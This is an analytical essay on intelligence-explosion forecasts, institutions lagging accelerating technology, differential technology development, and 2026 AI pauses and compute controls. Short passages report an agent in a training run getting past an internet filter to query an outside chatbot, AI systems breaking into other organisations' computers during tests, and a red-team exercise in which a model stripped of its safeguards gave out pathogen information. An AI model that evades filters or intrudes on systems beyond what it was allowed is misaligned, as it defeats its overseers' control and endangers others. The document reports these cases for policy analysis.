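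Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. A 25-fold annual increase in AI research effort is growth of 2,400%, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster. The 600 figure compares growth rates, not amounts of research. But even if AI effort started at 1% of human effort, it would reach about a quarter of human effort after one year and nearly six times human effort after two.

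MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match the research effort of all humans within two decades, and perhaps well within one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a more direct estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model produces) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. The hardware could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with roughly ten million human researchers in the world. The calculation assumes that AI reaches expert level without costing more to run than it does today, and that OpenAI uses all this hardware for research.

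Growth in research effort could slow a good deal after AI matches human effort without changing MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They gave roughly even odds that AI would accelerate its own improvement, though their forecast does not require it. Evidence that the self-improvement loop is still too weak to sustain itself therefore counts mainly against the faster versions of the forecast.

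### From more research to more technology

Ten times the research produces less than ten times the progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse model both effects and calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years, nearly doubling every year. In the conservative scenario, the growth factor is more than 10,000 times larger, but it yields only a little over three centuries of progress.

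Much research also depends on laboratories, equipment and experiments that take a fixed time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. They argue that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments. People directed by AI could run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots and automated factories to build more robots and factories, so industrial output might double every few years or even months.

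In making this allowance, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that enough extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. But under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project's time goes to steps that nobody can shorten, the project can never run more than ten times as fast. Although simulation and better planning would lower that share, MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate by how much, so their factor of ten is a guess about the point on which their conclusion most depends.

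They reply that the overall pace is an average across fields, so the slowest fields do not set it. If half of all fields ran 19 times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the average speedup would be tenfold. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would probably speed up most, and particle physics and drug development less. This answers the objection about the average but changes the forecast, because a century's worth of progress concentrated in software and mathematics would put different institutions under pressure than progress that also brought new medicines, aircraft and weapons.

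### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. An aircraft crosses the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

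Taken literally, this is a universal speed-up. Kennedy would also think ten times as fast, so 20 minutes would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this, and call their actual concern "asymmetric acceleration". They point out that speeding up only technology is like slowing down everything else, so they offer another version in which the century still lasts a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

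That version is the better guide. Leaders on both sides would still think and negotiate at human speed, so faster invention alone would not shorten a missile crisis to 31 hours. But leaders would face more crises each year and have less time to understand the weapons involved. Pulling Bostrom's lever for macro-structural development in the fast direction would have these effects.

Many institutions also follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At ten times the present pace, 150 days' worth of technological change would happen in those 15 days. Elections are even further apart. In the compressed century, a president who took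 office in 1925 would end a four-year term with technology at the level of 1965.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. As the economic models showed, the total risk need not rise with it. Speed increases the total risk only if people handle each invention worse than they would with more time. The argument that technology will outrun institutions is meant to show that they will.

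### What can wait for better AI

One objection is that only alignment needs attention now, because a misaligned superintelligence that takes over would make the other problems irrelevant, and an aligned one could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as drug discovery, where searching by hand today helps only until AI takes over the search and does far more. They reject it for problems that arrive before AI can help, and for problems that people can solve only in advance.

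| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | AI would soon overtake the early work |
| Nanotechnology, and technology for reshaping people's preferences | Mostly | Both will probably come late, though a few people should build expertise now |
| Someone using AI to seize a country or an AI company | No | AI well short of superintelligence may be enough, and the winner would control what comes later |
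| AI that damages public reasoning | No | It may come before AI that can help to govern it |
| Rules on autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
| New treaties and institutions, and training for officials | No | They take years, and superintelligence might not shorten this much |
| Agreements to share power | No | The winner of a race has no reason to sign |

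The last row depends on uncertainty. Suppose the United States and China each value a share of the world's future resources by its square root, so that the first tenth is worth far more to them than the last. A country with a one-in-five chance of getting everything values that gamble at 0.2. It values a guaranteed fifth at 0.45, so it would sign a treaty that promised one. Once it knows it has won, keeping everything is worth 1, and it has no selfish reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about politics within a country, where almost everybody might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control. Even if a treaty were signed in time, making the winner comply would be harder than getting it signed.

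People could sometimes postpone the problem. Countries might agree to ban sending probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while, so that superintelligence could help work out fair rules before anyone claims them. People could also get AI help sooner by collecting the data a useful system would need or by changing procurement rules. In early 2025, US and UK government officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting useful AI even a few months earlier could make an enormous difference during an intelligence explosion.

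It is less clear that early rules would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But for most of that time hardly anyone could have profited by breaking it. People would have far more to gain by breaking rules that governments write now, and those rules might not fit the technologies that arrive.

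### Could institutions speed up too?

Institutions can also slow technology down. A company cannot sell a medicine until regulators approve it, so in fields like this technology cannot get far ahead of institutions. Chan and colleagues list regulation, along with slow experiments and supply chains for specialised materials, among the reasons why even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology. But regulation slows technology in this way only where developers need permission. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues warn that those systems could automate a large share of AI research without outsiders being able to see it.

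AI might also speed up the response. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, where both are mostly digital, although defenders may still have to wait for people in their own organisations to make decisions. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) names three things that AI capabilities might outpace if AI improved itself: technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. AI could help with all three, but only the first consists mainly of research.

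AI could make each hour of deliberation more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI systems that check arguments, forecast the effects of policies and find agreements that two governments would both accept. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. However, politicians often choose advisers for loyalty and may choose AI advice the same way. People who know that AI can argue persuasively for anything may also become harder to convince when it is right.

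Suppose a new regulation takes 24 months, with six spent on analysis and drafting and 18 on consultation, negotiation and votes. If AI made the analysis and drafting instantaneous, the regulation would still take 18 months. To match a tenfold acceleration of technology, it would have to take 2.4 months. Officials could achieve that only by cutting most of the consultation and negotiation, which exist partly so that the people affected can object.

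Governments could instead work on many more regulations at once, with AI doing much of the staff work. This would prevent a backlog, but each rule would still arrive 18 months after somebody saw the need for it, and by then technology would have advanced as much as it does in 15 years at today's pace. It would also do little for cabinets, supreme courts and voters, who can attend to only a few questions at a time.

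A third possibility is to make the decisions early. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare emergency plans now for several kinds of extreme AI progress and activate them as evidence arrives. Such a plan can take effect as soon as someone confirms that its conditions hold. But it covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many of the last century's main challenges and ideas were not even close to foreseeable in 1925.

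Institutions could keep pace with a tenfold acceleration if the most dangerous technologies needed official permission, if governments had settled the main questions beforehand, or if the slow parts of decision-making turned out to be mostly analysis. They could also hand the decisions to AI. That would solve the problem of speed, but Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research themselves, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something is going wrong. The same could happen to a government that delegated its decisions, and it might no longer be under human control.

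### When forecasters expect it

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They do not put a probability on it, but they say people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within the next few years. They add that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out AI research projects that last months.

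That date comes from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. This length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Over two years, the faster trend would multiply it by 256 and the slower one by about 11.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress might become once AI did all AI research, using historical estimates of how much software improves when research effort grows. On the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take 17 months, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The average is very uncertain, and for two of the three research fields behind it, the plausible range includes values at which progress slows down. If each doubling instead took 31% longer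 than the last, nine doublings would take about twelve and a half years. The calculation leaves out shortages of data and computing power. Researchers may also be unable to divide the work up indefinitely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI on how this could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast (the date by which he thinks the chance is 50%) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in a further update that year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists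 another update, from November 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The "after all" refers to a history of revisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that when the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but revisions this large within two years show that no single date is very reliable.

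Other forecasters expect a longer wait, though for more demanding milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

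Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test against people trying to expose it as an AI, along with other tests, including robotics. In February 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the combined forecast was mid-2030. By July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus had moved to October 2032.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
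|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, early 2026 | A company would give up its software engineers before its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, by extrapolation |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general system that passes conversation, robotics and other tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

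These dates conflict less than they seem. A company could automate its programming in 2028 and still take many years to build a system that outperforms good lawyers, managers and teachers. The forecasts differ mainly in how quickly the later milestones follow the earlier ones, which depends on whether AI research accelerates once AI does most of it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam sees no sign of an intelligence explosion yet. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. Flat results are good evidence that the acceleration has not begun, but weaker evidence about what will happen when AI can do the parts of research that still slow people down.

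*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers that the group AI Impacts carried out in late 2023. The survey asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They disagreed about whether faster or slower would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority. That priority concerns relative speed, and people can support it whatever overall pace they prefer. Because the survey was done well before the incidents and advances of 2026, it is weak evidence of what researchers want now.

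AI researchers know more than most people about how close AI is to automating their own work, and those inside the companies can see data that outsiders cannot. Their employers also gain if investors believe that AI will soon be very powerful, though that hardly explains why some of them signed a paper warning that it might escape human control. But none of them has special knowledge of how quickly a parliament or a regulator can change. All the dates in the table are for the technology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer examples and a thought experiment about institutions but no measured rate of change. Forecasters could start to fill this gap by predicting how long governments will take to pass a binding rule after the first public evidence of a dangerous AI capability. Many of those predictions could be checked within a few years, unlike a forecast for 2050.

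## Attempts to change which technology comes first

Forecasts take the speed of technology as given, but people can try to change it. They can speed up protective technologies, slow dangerous ones, or bring forward a technology that makes a later one safer. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turn Bostrom's principle into advice for governments and research funders. They argue that the principle is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They find both sometimes possible.

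### Speeding up protection

Sandbrink and colleagues recommend advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. A defensive technology leaves it unchanged but reduces its harm, and a substitute does the same job with less risk. The table gives examples from *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors.

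| Type | Example | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Coded locks on nuclear weapons, from the 1960s | Unauthorised use |
| Safety | Capturing carbon at power plants | Climate change |
| Defensive | Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones | Injuries in car crashes |
| Defensive | Vaccines against a whole class of viruses | Engineered pathogens |
| Substitute | Solar power | Emissions from fossil fuels |
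| Substitute | Replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals | Damage to the ozone layer |

Inventing a protective technology helps only if people use it. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, took many years to adopt them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Sandberg considers solar power better evidence than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings that people can speed up a chosen technology. Those two projects probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power improved through persistent support in peacetime. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments have doubled, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price by 89%. Early buyers therefore made panels cheaper for later buyers.

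Alignment research may not respond to extra money as well as solar power did. Sandberg notes that technical fixes work best when they improve something that already exists and everyone can agree on whether they worked. Engineers had working solar panels to improve, and anyone could check the price. Alignment researchers have some methods they can improve and check in this way, but none is yet known to work on a superintelligence.

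Protective work does have an advantage when people disagree about what to build. If ten groups could each release a dangerous technology, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 65%. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, supports the objection that if one developer holds back, another will go ahead. But Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective work. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of recognising the value of a new vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 65%.

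### Protection without a trusted authority

In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, brought a version of this idea to a wider audience in an essay. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a techno-optimist manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted people to favour technologies that protect over those that harm. He called this defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

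Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, adds that protection should not depend on having good people in charge. He imagines a new virus in 2042. Cheap air testers detect it, ventilation and filters already slow its spread, and within weeks hospitals can make a vaccine from openly published instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected. This is enough to end an outbreak that, twenty years earlier, might have been five times worse than COVID, and nobody has to force the other 40%.

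Buterin prefers decentralised defence to centrally controlled defence because a central authority can itself be dangerous. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air. However, some protection cannot be decentralised. People can filter their own air, but they cannot protect themselves from a superintelligence that somebody else has built.

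80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found technology start-ups, launched a programme specifically for defensive acceleration after Buterin's first essay. Start-ups are well suited to speeding up products that customers will pay for, such as air filters and secure software, but they do less for protection that few customers would buy for themselves, such as measures to prevent extinction.

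The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there might be too little time to build all this protection. Half a century might be enough, but his critics thought that AI might match humans within three years and become superintelligent three years later. In that case, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the bad ones. Buterin accepted this and proposed a way to slow them.

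### When safety costs most

How much protection people need may also change as a technology improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares fire safety in buildings with computer security. Once engineers know how to build with fire-resistant materials, they can reuse the solution at little cost. Computer security has no such final solution, because each new kind of system gives attackers new openings.

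Cotton-Barratt defines a "safety tax" as the ratio of total spending on safety to total spending on capability. The tax needed to keep a technology safe can rise to a peak and then fall to a lower, permanent level. He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

Because the tax is a ratio of cumulative safety spending to cumulative capability spending, a moderate rise in it requires a large increase in safety spending. Suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability and $10 billion on safety, and a tax of 10% has been enough. While they spend another $100 billion on capability, the tax they need rises to 30%. Total safety spending must then reach $60 billion, so they have to spend $50 billion in the second period, five times as much as in the first. A company that kept paying 10% would go from safe to unsafe without changing its policy.

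Safety work done early counts towards the total needed, so funders can prepare for the period when the most is required. But Cotton-Barratt notes that people may not know how hard the problem is, in which case their estimates of how much work is needed will vary widely. A regulator could not then simply require companies to do the right amount.

### Safety research that helps capability

Money spent on safety can also speed up the development of dangerous technology. There is a long dispute about this effect in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language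 models from text generators into chatbots that millions of people would use.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that this was predictable. When a danger affects customers immediately and visibly, companies have a strong incentive to remove it. Sales of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen sees the same incentive behind RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from written principles. Both make AI safer in ways that customers notice, which makes it more attractive and so speeds up its development. Companies have much less incentive to address harms that are slow, hard to see or borne by people other than their customers.

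The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought RLHF had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, because companies would have found other ways to make language models useful. He also thought that avoiding it would have hidden what the models could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt when people found out.

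The two positions disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI progress, which nobody can observe directly. In the earlier example of capability and preparedness, some spillover is acceptable as long as the research speeds up preparedness proportionally more than capability. If it makes preparedness grow 20% faster and capability 10% faster, the risk falls from 37% to 34%. If preparedness still grows 20% faster but capability grows 30% faster, the risk rises to 40%.

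Safety again gains proportionally more because it is the smaller field. In the earlier example of 500 people working on control and 50,000 building AI, a discovery that helps each field as much as 50 extra researchers would speeds up control by 10% and AI development by only 0.1%. A greater concern is that the discovery might make AI more profitable and attract investment. If investors responded by paying for another 5,000 capabilities researchers, both fields would grow by about 10% and safety would lose its advantage.

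Safety scores can improve even when safety is not gaining on capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Many safety scores closely tracked capability, so a company could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. The improvement might be real, since a model that knows more can make fewer false statements. But if it would have come with greater capability anyway, funding it as safety research does not change whether safety or capability advances faster.

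Chen's experiment has since shown that researchers can improve a model's behaviour without building a larger model. It did not test whether better behaviour would also make the models easier to sell, which was the main way RLHF could have sped up AI.

Nielsen also objects to relying on alignment methods because, even if careful developers align their own systems, other people can build unaligned ones or remove the safeguards. He cites an exercise in which participants openly tried to get information about a deadly influenza virus from two versions of a language model. The original usually refused, but a version altered to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information. They might have found it elsewhere, but the exercise showed that the model's safeguards could be removed.

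### Changing the order

Technologies need not arrive in any particular order. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to cross the oceans before they invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Sandberg adds that some inventions go unmade for a long time because nobody invests in them, even though people know how to make them, so a funder may be able to make one arrive sooner.

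Encryption is a current example of people deliberately trying to change which technology comes first. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are trying to introduce encryption that can resist such a computer before anyone builds one. Conditions are unusually favourable in this case because the danger is specific, the protection acts on it directly, and strengthening encryption does little to help people build quantum computers.

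Technology couplings, in which work on one technology leads to another, can defeat plans to change which technology comes first. Bostrom's main example in *The strategic picture* is whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in detail and running a working copy on a computer. An emulation might be safer than other kinds of advanced AI because it would start with human motives that people understand. Someone might therefore want to speed up the research so that emulation comes first.

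But researchers would learn a lot about how brains work before they could copy a whole one. Other people could use this knowledge to build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without having a human's personality or values. Bostrom thought that such AI might be more dangerous than AI designed from first principles. Trying to get brain emulation first for the sake of safety could therefore lead to a more dangerous kind of AI.

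Suppose emulation carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, AI designed from first principles 40% and brain-inspired AI 60%. If nobody intervenes, AI designed from first principles arrives first. If a funder promotes emulation, either emulation or brain-inspired AI will come first. Promoting emulation lowers the risk only if emulation is then more likely than brain-inspired AI to come first.

Bostrom also pointed out that after emulation, people or emulations would probably go on to build other kinds of AI. If that later transition carries a 15% risk, the total risk with emulation first is 32%, and emulation has to come first at least 71% of the time. A funder therefore has to consider what the research leads to before and after the technology they want, as well as the technology itself.

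### Restraints that held

Slowing a technology avoids spillover, but critics doubt that it works. Sandberg's historical examples give them some support. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption by controlling exports. It largely failed, because code is easy to copy and online commerce was growing. A 1996 law barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos, but private companies and US states paid for the work.

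Other restraints lasted, such as the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention, which banned the hostile use of techniques that change the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Armies still have no useful way to control the weather. It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to this, since cloud seeding in the Vietnam War had been limited and unreliable, and nobody gave up an effective weapon.

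The ban on blinding laser weapons is a better test because production seemed imminent. Governments adopted the ban in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. The Red Cross called it the first time since 1868 that countries had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Countries have largely supported the ban, although some have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors, which may partly evade it.

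Sandberg finds that bans tend to work if a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, and if a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail if many people want the technology and can make it cheaply in secret. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. He adds that research and commercial development are easier to restrain than the technology itself, because scientists and companies usually work in the open and want to stay within the law.

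AI meets some of these conditions but not others. The most advanced systems need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but demand for AI is enormous and no single authority governs all developers. Any given level of ability also becomes harder to control over time. Nielsen observes that GPT-3 was a huge and expensive model in 2020, but four years later many freely available models were far better, and some cost relatively little to train. Governments could therefore slow the most advanced systems more easily than they could control older ones.

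A restraint on AI also has to leave time for safety work, as a pause in biology once did. In July 1974, a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Only the riskier experiments stopped, and scientists used the interval to work out how to do them safely. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

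### A substitute that made a ban easier

Slowing a dangerous technology is easier when people have something to replace it with. Nielsen describes how refrigerator manufacturers switched from ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, to chemicals called CFCs. CFCs were much safer in the kitchen, but people took decades to learn that they were damaging the ozone layer. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the first treaties that every United Nations member ratified.

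Du Pont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, supported the restrictions after some hesitation, and other manufacturers followed. Du Pont had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and could expect to sell the replacements, known as HFCs, so it stood to gain from a ban that would otherwise have hurt it.

If governments stop an AI company from building more powerful systems, it has no comparable substitute to sell. It could sell safer or narrower systems, but customers may see them as worse products. Regulators can therefore expect less help from industry than they got from Du Pont, unless companies come to believe that an unrestrained race threatens them too.

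### The case for slowing AI

According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom proposed his principle as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay posted on the forum in December 2022, Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI should take slowing it more seriously. She reasoned that if AI might kill everybody, one option is to avoid building it, and noted that societies already hold back many potentially valuable technologies.

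Grace also disputed the idea that developers are trapped in an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off arming no matter what the other does. But if hurrying makes AI dangerous for everyone, including the winner, a developer may do better by holding back even if its rival does not.

Suppose a company values being first to build safe AI at 1, its rival being first at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If it holds back, it has an even chance of being first and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If it hurries, its chance of being first rises to 75% but the risk doubles to 40%, so its expected value falls to 0.6 × 0.875, or 0.525. Hurrying is better only if it keeps the risk below about 31%. Of two companies with the same values, the one that believes the risk is lower could therefore hurry while the other holds back.

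Buterin objects to slowing technology in general for two reasons. Technology has done so much good that delaying it means losing large benefits. Slowing down is also unstable, he argues, because whoever cheats most successfully will get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for some time, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not think it can work forever. Restraint on AI may not need to last forever, though, since ten years would be enough if researchers solved the control problem in that time.

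### Asking for a way to slow down

By 2026, many people inside AI companies wanted at least the option of going slower. Clark, who works at Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 467* that about 1,337 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

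The statement's signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the most advanced work deliberately, but they do not ask anyone to stop. They explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

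The people best placed to slow AI say that they need others to slow down too, so they partly concede the objection that rivals would catch up. The statement lists uses for the extra time, including developing security measures and strengthening oversight. It leaves open whether AI systems could keep automating alignment research while a limit on automated AI development was in force. A limit that also covered alignment research would remove much of the benefit.

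In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Companies are more likely to accept a limit if outside evaluators can check that their rivals are keeping to it, although evaluators do not slow anything by themselves.

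### What the 2026 pauses stopped

Both companies also stopped some of their own work that summer, after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for products for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until August 28. The pause covered only some work, so alignment researchers could in principle continue.

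*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a different combination, in which Anthropic stopped some safety work along with some training. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. The tests are part of safety work because they show how dangerous a model is, but halting them was sensible if they were causing break-ins.

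OpenAI's next pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India (September 2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Alignment researchers often need to test or run such models, so the pause as worded would also have halted some of their work, though they could still have used weaker models or worked on theory.

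OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A condition like this can change relative speeds more than a pause of fixed length can, because capabilities work has to wait until the safeguards are ready. It also gives the company a financial reason to move people to security. But OpenAI decides when the condition is met, and the safeguards are for containing agents rather than solving the whole control problem.

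The table adds a one-year pause in capabilities work to the earlier example, in which the risk is 37%. It shows how much the risk depends on what people do during the pause.

| During the pause | Preparedness on arrival | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work also stops | 40 | 37% |
| Safety work continues at half speed | 42 | 35% |
| Safety work continues normally | 44 | 33% |
| Safety work triples in speed | 52 | 27% |
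| Safety work continues, but capability later makes up the lost year | 40 | 37% |

A two-week pause with normal safety work would lower the risk by only about 0.14 percentage points. The pauses of 2026 were therefore too short for extra preparation time alone to make much difference. If they had any value, it was mainly in preventing immediate accidents and showing that a leading company can stop when it has a strong enough reason.

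Short pauses provide little evidence about whether rivals would catch up during a longer one. A company that is several months ahead can pause for two weeks and keep its lead, but it could lose that lead by pausing for a year. If a less careful company took its place, the risk might rise even though the first company's safety work had gone well.

### Hardware that piles up

The last row of the table represents the overhang objection. If companies keep buying chips while they are barred from training larger models, they will have more computing power when the pause ends and may quickly catch up. In the simple example, catching up only cancels the benefit of the pause. It does harm if people learn about safety by working with each generation of AI and companies skip some generations as they catch up.

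Suppose half of preparedness comes from such experience, as in the earlier variation. If capability jumps by 10 units after the pause and nobody learns anything from the levels in between, preparedness on arrival falls to 38 and the risk rises to 39%. A pause that ends with a sudden jump can therefore be slightly worse than no pause. The problem is smaller if companies resume gradually, or if the pause also covers chip production.

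If weaker measures such as legal liability were not enough to slow AI, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if they receive three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military connection. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so the authorities could not exempt a favoured company.

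This design partly answers the objection that others will go on building AI, because if a company refused to cooperate, its chips would stop working. Ordinary consumers' computers would be unaffected. But the plan depends on manufacturers fitting the component to nearly all industrial chips before the emergency. It also depends on nobody being able to remove the component, and on governments letting other institutions switch off their armies' chips. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster, and notes that safety rules usually exempt them.

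The cut would also be temporary if factories kept producing chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips quadrupled every year, as one company's computing power does in Gan's scenario. If only 10% of the stock could run, the usable amount would return to its level before the cut after about 20 months. If only 1% could run, this would take about 40 months. When the signatures resumed, the whole stock would become available at once.

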